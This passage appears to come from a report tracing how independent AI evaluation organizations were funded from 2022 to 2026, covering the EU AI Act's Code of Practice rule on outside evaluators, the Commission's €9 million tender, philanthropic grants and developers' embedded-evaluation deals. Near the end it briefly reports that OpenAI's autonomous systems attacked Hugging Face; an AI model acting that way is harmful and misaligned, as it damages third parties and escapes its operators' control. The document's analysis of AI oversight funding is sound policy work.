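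The US government therefore does little to explain why new evaluators were founded in 2023–2025. They probably could not have credibly budgeted for its money. It may have encouraged some founders by treating evaluation as important, and it gave Apollo and others a way to influence standards.

### A proposal to accredit and fund evaluators

By September 2026, people were still calling for the government to create the market that the demand view assumes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by developers or companies the developers choose. They contrast this with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products.

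The UK and US institutes also test models, though only when developers agree, so "entirely" is too strong. The gap Garcia and Siegel Singh describe is mainly a lack of independence, and they share Apollo's 2023 worry about developers choosing their own auditors.

One proposal would place a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay it fees to fund the audits, and it would choose the auditor for each one. An auditor would then have no reason to please the company it was examining. The proposal is partly modeled on financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts.

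One of Garcia and Siegel Singh's four recommendations is to create sustainable funding for new entrants to AI auditing, which suggests that government demand was not already supporting those entrants. Their plan would suit new evaluators because the clearinghouse could send them work before they had built relationships with developers. Accreditation might put them at a disadvantage if the standards favoured firms with long records and large compliance departments.

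Liu's proposal for the classified tests would do less for new organizations, because she wants the Defense Department to appoint existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and government contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They could start much sooner than a network of new auditors.

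The clearinghouse's weak point is that developers could decline to join. A developer confident in its model might pay for an independent evaluation to reassure customers, but one that expected a bad result could stay out. Auditors would then lose the fee and the chance to examine the models that most needed it. They would probably have a steady income only if the law required outside evaluation.

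## What the EU AI Act requires and what the Commission bought

Of the three governments, only the EU legally requires testing of frontier models. It has also bought evaluations through a tender worth about €9 million. Few organizations founded in 2023–2025 could have earned money from either during those years, because the requirement first applied in August 2025 and work under the tender seems to have begun in January 2026.

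### Which developers have the duty

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception.

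Few companies train models on this scale. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the frontier. Evaluators would have more potential customers if the Commission ignored this advice.

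Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The article does not require outside testing. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding by itself, mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a provider could argue that internal tests are enough.

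The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance on how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while other providers have to show this to the AI Office in some other way.

By early August 2025, the companies that had signed the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. The Code covered most of the leading Western developers from the start, including several that already used outside evaluators.

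### The rule on outside evaluators

The Code's rule applies separately to each systemic risk. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers.

A provider must add any other risks it identifies. For each risk, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

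The European Commission (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. The provider must also have no control over the evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator can presumably charge a fee, but the definition does not specify how much income from one company counts as dependence. A young evaluator whose first large customer supplies most of its revenue might therefore not qualify. Donations or government contracts would make it easier to qualify.

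To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The Code suggests that a testing team can show its expertise through, for example, a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years' work in the field. A new organization could therefore qualify through its founders' earlier work, though it would still have to pay for security.

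Outside evaluators must receive adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about as long as the UK institute's slower tests take. Most of the other requirements are looser, and evaluators will have to negotiate what "adequate" and "as appropriate" mean in each case.

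The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can also serve if it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report. The provider then has to show three things about its new model:

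- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general capabilities or of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk.
- It has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

The second exception applies if the provider looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The provider must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint one, it may rely on its own tests but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

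In August 2025 this second exception looked likely to matter. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, reported that few outside organizations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Developers therefore had a plausible excuse for not finding an evaluator, but each new evaluator that answered a public call would weaken that excuse. A public call would also help evaluators with no contacts at the developer.

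The Code also requires providers of models already on the market to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of those models, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements could help a new organization build a reputation, but they do not oblige the provider to pay for the work.

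Even the rule on testing before release does not explicitly require providers to pay an evaluator. A provider might use a government institute, which tests models for free and does not depend on the provider financially. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator does not clearly exclude such institutes. If the AI Office accepted their tests, the rule would create less paid work than it appears to.

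### How a provider would apply the rule

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code wants to release a new programming model in the EU on 2 March 2026. Training took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer also sells an older general-purpose model, released in February 2025, which it hopes to use as the reference. It runs the same benchmarks on both, with these invented results:

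| What the benchmark measures | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 72% | 71% |
| Chemistry and biology | 45% | 44% |
| Autonomous action | 30% | 30% |
| Manipulation | 50% | 49% |
| Hacking | 38% | 57% |

The new model is better than the reference model only at hacking. If the developer knows of no other relevant difference, it can skip outside evaluation for CBRN risks, loss of control and manipulation. It cannot skip it for cyberattacks, because the new model's hacking score of 57% is far above the reference model's 38%.

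The developer opens a public call for a cyber evaluator, and three organizations apply. The first earns most of its income from this developer, so it is probably not independent. The second has good hackers but no secure way to handle an unreleased model. The developer hires the third, which is only two years old but has adequate security and staff who designed a widely used hacking test.

The call and the evaluation each take 20 business days, or eight weeks in total, so the developer has to open the call by about 5 January. If the third organization had not applied, the developer could have gone ahead with its own cyber tests, provided it allowed for the added uncertainty.

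If the new model had been a flagship that scored 85% on general capabilities, the developer would have lost the exception for all four risks, even if the model's chemistry score had fallen. Companies usually release a flagship because it is more capable than the last one, so the first exception will mainly help with smaller or cheaper models.

### When the rule could first have paid anyone

The law took more than four years to get from a proposal to a duty to test models:

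| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without separate duties for general-purpose models |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts a version with duties for the developers of such models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on the main terms, including duties for models with systemic risk |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
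| Autumn 2024 | Independent experts begin leading the drafting of the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |

Developers could therefore have paid evaluators to help them comply with the Act for about five months of 2023–2025, or perhaps slightly longer if they hired them in advance. An evaluator founded in 2023 would have needed other money for its first two years.

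Even in those five months the pressure was weak, because the Commission could not yet fine providers. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission (2024) also pointed to special rules that give models already on the market until 2027 to comply. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters named as examples of models with systemic risk, all came out before August 2025. Developers replace their models so quickly that they may withdraw many of these older ones before the deadline.

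Enforcement began as planned in 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act, mainly those on "high-risk" uses of AI, did not change the date for models with systemic risk. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that enforcement would begin that Sunday, and that the Commission had named CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the systemic risks.

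Founders could have expected demand as early as summer 2023, because Parliament's version of the Act mentioned independent experts as one way to evaluate models. However, the final Act did not require developers to use them, so the Code's drafters had to write their own requirement. Until July 2025 nobody could be sure that this requirement would survive or what exceptions it would have. Anyone who started an evaluator in 2023 because of the Act was therefore betting on a requirement that did not yet exist. Apollo's 2023 auditing plan seems to have been such a bet, though not necessarily on the EU alone.

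### How much work the rule could create

The drafters estimated 5 to 15 providers. If each released one new model a year that needed outside evaluation for all four risks, the rule would require 20 to 60 evaluations a year. At 20 business days each, a team working without a break could complete about 12 a year, so roughly two to five teams could do all the work.

If each provider released three such models a year, 5 to 15 teams would be enough. The real number would probably be higher, because several developers may release models in the same month and a team of biologists cannot do the work of a team of hackers. Some uplift studies also take longer than 20 days. Still, the rule probably creates enough work for only a few specialized organizations, and existing ones could take much of it.

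A delayed release may cost a developer more than an evaluation would, so an evaluator that can start immediately may be able to charge a high fee. This again favours organizations that already have staff and other clients.

### Whether developers hired evaluators because of the Code

There is little sign so far that the Code led developers to hire outside evaluators they would not have hired anyway. Some developers were using outside evaluators long before the Code existed. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, and OpenAI had METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs test o3 before launching it in April 2025. If OpenAI hired the same organizations for its next model, it would comply with the Code without changing its behaviour.

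The Frontier Model Forum's report also shows that outside assessment was already established in August 2025, although the Forum's members differed in their aims and approaches. An advocate of the Code could answer that a company in a hurry can easily abandon a voluntary practice. Before the Code, outside evaluators often had limited time, access and information. A rule that gave them four weeks instead of one could increase their income even if the number of customers stayed the same.

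The best evidence that the Code had an effect would be that a developer which had tested only in-house signed it and then hired its first outside evaluator. A public call for evaluators that cited the Code would also count. There is no clear public example of either so far, though a hire could easily go unnoticed. Signatories must report to the AI Office on how outside evaluators contributed, but they have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

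The Code may also affect companies through their reputations. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, used it as a standard to compare eight developers' external testing before release. These included Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, and three Chinese developers. Reputational pressure could lead a company to hire an evaluator even where the law did not require it, but its effect would be difficult to separate from the company's other reasons.

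### Why the Commission needed contractors

Article 89 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office monitor whether providers comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability.

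These powers took effect in August 2026, so the Commission had to prepare its tests before then. It had few people who could do this. In 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in that unit and advised the Commission to copy the UK institute, which headhunted researchers and paid them much more than ordinary officials earn. If the Commission follows that advice, the British experience suggests it may later buy more labour and less original research.

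### The €9 million tender

In spring 2025, the Commission announced its plan to buy help. On 2 May, MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported a €9 million tender, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total as €9,080,000. The tender formally opened on 10 July, the day the Commission published the Code, and closed on 25 August.

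Bidders therefore had 46 days, compared with the 17 that NIST allowed for its biology and chemistry tests, and anyone who saw the first announcement had almost four months. The values below are from the spring and add up to €9.08 million. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on a Romanian tender site, gives a slightly higher estimated value of €9.33 million, and the reason for the increase is unclear.

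| Lot | Subject | Value | Lead contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.80m | FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.00m | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80m | Unconfirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | Unconfirmed |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.20m | Technopolis Group |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08m | Unconfirmed |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists similar tasks for the first five lots, in varying amounts. Contractors and officials first hold workshops to work out how a model might cause harm and what level of capability would be worrying. Contractors then build new tests for the Commission's private use and add existing public tests to the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. The Commission can order red teaming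 or uplift studies when it needs them.

Keeping the new tests private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. It also probably prevents the contractor from selling the same tests to a developer, so the Commission's fee has to cover the cost of building them.

Lot 5 covers wider social harms, such as discrimination and threats to freedom of speech. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* also lists the erosion of democratic processes. The UK institute had dropped bias from its remit five months before bidding opened, so the Commission was offering bias evaluators some of the work they might have hoped to get in Britain.

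Lot 6 is for software and cloud infrastructure that the AI Office can use to run agent tasks, and a method for using them. It covers tests from all the risk areas. Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation software, already did part of this job. That may have made the lot easier for a small company to deliver, but harder to win with its own product.

### Who won

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that studies AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), a notice by FAR.AI's staff. The work lasts three years. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor.

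Small specialists can qualify together by dividing the work, as this group did. FAR.AI has experience attacking models, SecureBio knows biology and SaferAI does the risk modelling. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, works on how an attack might unfold, and Equistamp builds the tests. SecureBio will also compare models' results with those of human experts. It had completed part of its contribution, including its Virology Capabilities Test, before it won the contract, so the Commission is paying partly for existing work.

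Technopolis Group, an established policy consultancy, won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the firm's collaborators as the large Dutch research organization TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project's first meeting took place in January 2026, and the work runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had already worked with the AI Office, helping it prepare the Code.

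These two groups contain 13 organizations, counting the two universities. At most three were founded in 2023–2025, and neither group's leader is among them. SaferAI and Equistamp appear to date from 2023, and the age of Nemesys Insights is unconfirmed. The other ten existed before 2023. Including the leaders of the other four lots could change this count considerably.

At least four of the six organizations in the CBRN group were founded in 2022 or later, but none of the seven in the Technopolis group appears to have been. One likely reason is that policy consultancies have studied discrimination and free speech for years, but few had tested whether a model could help make a weapon. The CBRN award shows that young AI safety organizations did bid, although SamuelK complained in a forum post that July that they were not applying.

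This supports the demand view better than most of the British contracts do, because a competition drew young specialist organizations into a joint bid. But all of the organizations known to be young already existed when the Commission announced the tender. The number of bids for each lot is also unconfirmed, so FAR.AI's group may have had several rivals or none.

### What one organization might receive

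If the three partners in the CBRN group shared the €1.8 million equally and paid nothing to subcontractors, each would receive €600,000 over three years, or €200,000 a year. An equal split among all six organizations would give each €100,000 a year. Equal shares are unlikely, because the leader has more to manage and some subcontractors may work for only a few weeks. If FAR.AI took half the money, it would receive €300,000 a year.

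The higher estimate of the tender's value would add little to each partner's share. Even if the whole extra €250,000 went to the CBRN lot, an equal share for three partners would rise only to about €228,000 a year. In the Technopolis group, an equal split of €1.2 million among seven organizations over three years would give each about €57,000 a year, although the academics may receive much less than the companies.

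A partner with €200,000 a year could hire one or two specialists, depending on their location and computing needs. Over three years, an equal partner in the CBRN group would receive less than half the amount of Apollo's startup grant from Open Philanthropy. A contract of this size can help an existing evaluator add a line of work, but it could not pay for a new organization like Apollo.

A partner in the CBRN group can plan a salary for three years, an advantage the UK institute's early contractors did not have. But the total is modest. If all six lots run for three years, the Commission will spend about €3 million a year, roughly a sixth of the average value of the British contracts.

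An evaluator might combine this income with fees from developers, but the two roles can conflict. An organization that tested a model for its developer and later for the AI Office would be checking its own work. With only 5 to 15 providers to serve, a small evaluator may have to choose between working for the regulator and working for the companies it regulates.

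## Whether the organizations or the government money came first

Wherever the order is known, new evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, had other funding before they had government money. The order is harder to determine for Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, because both won British government contracts within about a year of starting.

### Founding dates and first funding

The table covers organizations that were founded between 2022 and 2025, are independent of governments, universities and developers, and test frontier models or work on ways to test them. It begins in 2022 to include some organizations founded before any government was buying. It excludes companies that added evaluation to an older business, such as Trail of Bits and Signature Science. It also omits Nemesys Insights, whose founding date is unconfirmed. A dash means unconfirmed, so an organization with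 a dash may still have had that kind of income.

| Organization | Started | Earliest known grant | Earliest known government money | Other income or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mid-2022, as a team at ARC | ARC's donors, 2022 | UK institute and EU AI Office, dates unconfirmed | Free model access from developers |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | – | European Commission, 2026 | – |
| SecureBio | About 2022 | AI Safety Fund, probably first round | US institute, October 2025 | – |
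| Epoch AI | 2022 | – | DSIT, 2024–25 | Anthropic, xAI, METR |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Open Philanthropy, June 2023 | UK institute, probably February 2024 | AI developers; investors |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | 2023 | – | UK institute, January 2024 | – |
| Palisade Research | About 2023 | – | – | – |
| SaferAI | About 2023 | – | UK institute, October 2025 | – |
| Equistamp | About 2023 | – | European Commission, as a subcontractor, 2026 | – |
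| FutureHouse | 2023 | – | UK institute, January 2024 | – |
| Haize Labs | 2024 (launch) | – | – | – |
| Gray Swan | 2024 (launch) | – | – | – |
| Transluce | October 2024 (launch) | – | – | – |
| AVERI | 2025 | – | – | – |

Years without a month are approximate. Haize Labs and Gray Swan may have started work some months before they launched publicly.

These 14 are not a fair sample. FutureHouse, SaferAI and Equistamp are easy to find because governments published their names, whereas an evaluator with only private customers might not appear in any public record. The table therefore probably overstates the share of new evaluators that receive government money.

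FAR.AI and SecureBio each existed for about three years or more before their first known government contract, so they must have had other income. SecureBio had a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, among the projects the fund supported. Evaluators had used the test on OpenAI's GPT-5 before the fund made its second round of grants in November 2025, so the grant probably came from the first round and preceded SecureBio's American contract.

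Pattern Labs best fits the view that government demand drew new organizations into the work. It started in the same year as the UK taskforce and had a contract with the institute by January 2024, and we know of no earlier grant. But it also tested models for OpenAI, which named it as an outside tester in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Its founders could have had developers in mind from the start. We don't know which month they began, so we cannot tell whether they had heard of the taskforce by then.

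FutureHouse won its contract just as quickly, but it mainly builds AI tools for biologists. The contract may have led it to work on evaluations, but probably wasn't the reason it was founded.

### Apollo from launch to first contract

Apollo's finances are the best documented of the group. Apollo announced its launch on 29 May 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023.

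That summer Apollo Research asked for money to hire three more researchers. Its request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, reported about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, and less than $200,000 from others. With the Open Philanthropy grant, this was enough to fund its existing team for about a year. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, who both worked at Anthropic and were distributing money for the crowdfunding site Manifund, then decided to give Apollo $300,000 between them.

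The UK institute awarded its first contract to Rethink Priorities, Apollo's fiscal sponsor, in February 2024. This is the earliest British contract that could have been for Apollo's work, and donors had already committed more than $2 million by then. The contract was probably for Apollo, but Apollo Research (2024) gives no date or amount for its work for the institute that would confirm this.

If the contract was Apollo's, its value of about $195,000 would have paid for about 10% of Apollo's first year. This estimate assumes that Apollo had 7 staff for four months and then grew steadily to 15 over the next eight, which adds up to about 9.7 staff-years. At $200,000 per staff-year, the figure Apollo used in its own planning, the year comes to roughly $1.9 million.

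Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo another $2,178,700 for general support. The two grants total $3.71 million, 19 times the value of the contract. When Rethink Priorities was its sponsor, Apollo told potential donors that it relied mainly on philanthropy.

In July 2025 the institute signed a second contract with Rethink Priorities, worth up to £5 million (about $6.75 million). That is 1.8 times the two Open Philanthropy grants combined, so it would change this comparison considerably if the work was Apollo's. But in December 2024 Apollo Research expected to leave Rethink Priorities, its sponsor, in the first quarter of 2025, and it had already obtained American non-profit status for its own foundation. If it left on time, Rethink Priorities had no obvious reason to sign a contract for it that July.

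Apollo Research seems to have left its sponsor late, because in January 2026 it still described itself as leaving, this time to become a company. Apollo could therefore have done some of the work, but either way the contract came more than two years after it was founded.

### How many researchers a contract pays for

In 2023 Apollo estimated that a researcher or engineer would cost it $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, visa sponsorship, computing and other overheads. Dividing a contract's value by these two figures gives a range for the staff-years it could fund.

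The February 2024 contract was worth £155,012, or $195,315 at about $1.26 to the pound. That pays for 0.8 staff-years at the higher cost and 1.3 at the lower. At the July 2025 rate of about $1.35, £5 million is $6.75 million, which pays for 27 to 45 staff-years.

The next table applies the same costs to other payments. It includes METR's grant from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an automated news summary, puts METR's share at about $17 million. The January 2024 contract uses a rate of $1.27.

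| Payment | In dollars | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| UK contract with Rethink Priorities, February 2024 | $0.20m | 0.8–1.3 |
| SecureBio's first US order, October 2025 | $0.33m | 1.3–2.2 |
| UK contract with Pattern Labs, January 2024 | $0.37m | 1.5–2.5 |
| Open Philanthropy's first grant to Apollo | $1.54m | 6.1–10.2 |
| Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apollo | $2.18m | 8.7–14.5 |
| UK contract with Rethink Priorities UK, July 2025 | $6.75m | 27–45 |
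| METR's share of the Audacious Project grant | $17m | 68–113 |

These ranges are too high for the later payments because researchers have become more expensive. If costs had risen by half by 2025, the £5 million contract would pay for 18 to 30 staff-years. METR, which is in California, probably pays its staff more than a London organization did in 2023.

Even so, the small contracts and the large one were different kinds of help. By May 2024 Apollo had 15 staff, who would have cost about $250,000 a month at $200,000 a year each. The first contract would have paid them for a little over three weeks. Apollo tries to keep at least six months of spending in reserve, so a contract of that size could not have replaced a donor.

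The £5 million contract could support 9 to 15 people for three years at Apollo's 2023 costs, which is enough to found an organization. But a new group with no finished work would have had a poor chance of winning it against 17 other bidders.

### Where the income comes from

METR describes its income more fully than most evaluators do. It says that it is funded by donations and that a "small part" of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, alongside foundations and individuals. Since the British award notices don't name METR, the institute probably gave it a grant, in which case published contracts understate how much government money reached new evaluators.

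METR does not take payment from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes, METR's founder, had said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

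METR does accept free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant". This is support in kind, because METR would otherwise have to buy the access or do fewer experiments. Barnes listed free access among the conflicting incentives METR faced.

Apollo has moved in the other direction. In 2024 it had income from donors, governments and developers but did not publish what share came from each. By December 2024 its partners included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo nonetheless wrote in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) that it still had room for funding. Since becoming a company, it has expected philanthropy to cover only part of the cost of its policy work and some of its research.

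Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, has sold its work to government, AI developers and another evaluator. Its *Support us* page lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2024–25, a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024, and model evaluations for xAI in 2025. The evaluator METR also hired it to build a software engineering benchmark, probably with donors' money.

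The AI Safety Fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, an average of about $333,000 and then $473,000. At Apollo's 2023 costs, a grant of either average size would pay for one to three staff-years, much like the small government contracts. The fund makes it less likely that one developer can influence an evaluator by threatening to withdraw its money, though the developers that finance the fund still share an interest in favourable results.

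Philanthropy was the main early source of income for METR and Apollo. Developers paid Apollo but gave METR only access to their models. Government money was probably a small share of each organization's income until at least the end of 2024, unless the UK institute's undated support for METR was much larger than its listing among dozens of donors suggests.

### Developers as customers

Developers were paying some outside evaluators well before 2026. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers every outside assessor compensation, either as direct payment or as help with the cost of using its models. Some assessors decline it, and payment does not depend on the results.

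The terms are less attractive to a new company than to a research group. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, an evaluator may use its work for research and publication, but not commercially. It must also get OpenAI's written approval before it publishes. An evaluator that builds a test under these terms may be unable to sell that test to anyone else.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. The new arrangements involve "embedded" evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access meant to resemble an employee's.

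The largest sum went to an established company, the consultancy Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's AI business Faculty, one of the UK taskforce's first contractors, is leading the work. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about nine times the average annual value of the British contracts, though some of it may not be fees for evaluators.

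Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for evaluation because no pooled or government fund exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic does not think evaluation should be financed this way. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other business to protect.

A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This was hard to reconcile with the Accenture deal, though Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money. Anthropic had also begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was working with SecureBio. Under its own policy, METR does this work without a fee, so a developer's growing interest in outside evaluation doesn't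 always bring the evaluator income.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with staff from four organizations, including Apollo Research. Apollo describes its part as a four-month pilot with six evaluators. If all six work full-time, that is two staff-years, which would cost $300,000 to $500,000 at Apollo's 2023 costs. That is more than the value of the first British contract. It is unconfirmed who is paying for the evaluators' time.

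Critics think OpenAI has offered too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

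Governments had some influence on this new demand. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But companies that had just alarmed the public also had their own reasons to invite outsiders in. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after details of the attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-like access.

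The White House mostly left the choice of evaluators to industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to be chosen as a third-party evaluator while companies waited for legislation or further action from the White House. Some officials and executives considered the existing safety groups, including METR, too close to the leading developers, although METR takes no money from those developers. Refusing fees does not fully answer such criticism, because an evaluator's staff may have worked for a developer or be married to someone with a role at one.

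This helps established contractors such as Booz Allen, a large defence and technology firm that already evaluates AI systems for clients and has few ties to the AI safety community. Developers' spending could therefore rise sharply while new evaluators receive only a small part of it, much as happened with the British contracts after March 2024.

### Organizations founded after the institutes opened

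Ten of the 14 organizations started before the two institutes opened in November 2023, counting FutureHouse, which launched at about that time. Haize Labs, Gray Swan, Transluce and AVERI started later, when their founders could see that both governments had set up institutes and that Britain was paying for tests. If government demand drew people in, the effect should be easiest to see in these four.

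It is not obvious from the award records that government money drew new organizations into the work. Nine of the ten earlier organizations have since received government money, counting METR's grant, Equistamp's subcontract and Apollo's probable contract. None of the later four is a named supplier in the British, American and European awards, though they may have received grants or prizes that those records leave out.

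The comparison is slightly unfair to the later group because its members have had less time. Comparing only each organization's first two years reduces this problem, since Apollo, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse had British contracts within about a year of starting, and Haize Labs, Gray Swan and Transluce have each had about two years since launch. With so few organizations, a single undisclosed contract could change the result.

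The later founders also started after the UK institute had begun hiring mainly consultancies. Someone who launched in mid-2024 because of the early awards to Pattern Labs and FutureHouse would have found few similar contracts afterward.

Two of the four, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, were more likely drawn by private customers than by government money. Both companies sell testing and security for AI systems, which thousands of businesses that use AI could buy. Most of the ten earlier organizations began as non-profits, so the later group does look somewhat more drawn by customers, but mainly by companies that build or use AI.

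Transluce and AVERI are non-profits. AVERI was founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It promotes outside auditing of frontier developers and does not aim to sell audits. It may have responded to the EU's rules or to the prospect of new ones, but if so, it entered the field to shape government demand rather than to sell to governments.

### What the order of events leaves open

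An organization that received donations before any government contract may still have expected demand for its work. Apollo planned, in the same 2023 appeal that listed its donors, to become a public benefit corporation within a year. It was considering private investors in case evaluations proved profitable and donations fell short. It also predicted that "lots of evals organizations" with no interest in catastrophic risk would appear, so it must have expected someone to pay them, though it did not say whether that would be governments or companies.

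Donors may also have been responding to governments. A funder that saw ministers taking an interest in evaluations in spring 2023 could reasonably have decided that a grant to an evaluator would achieve more than before. In that case, the Open Philanthropy grant would be partly an effect of government interest, although its award notice does not mention this. This explanation is less likely for METR, because its team was already at work in 2022.

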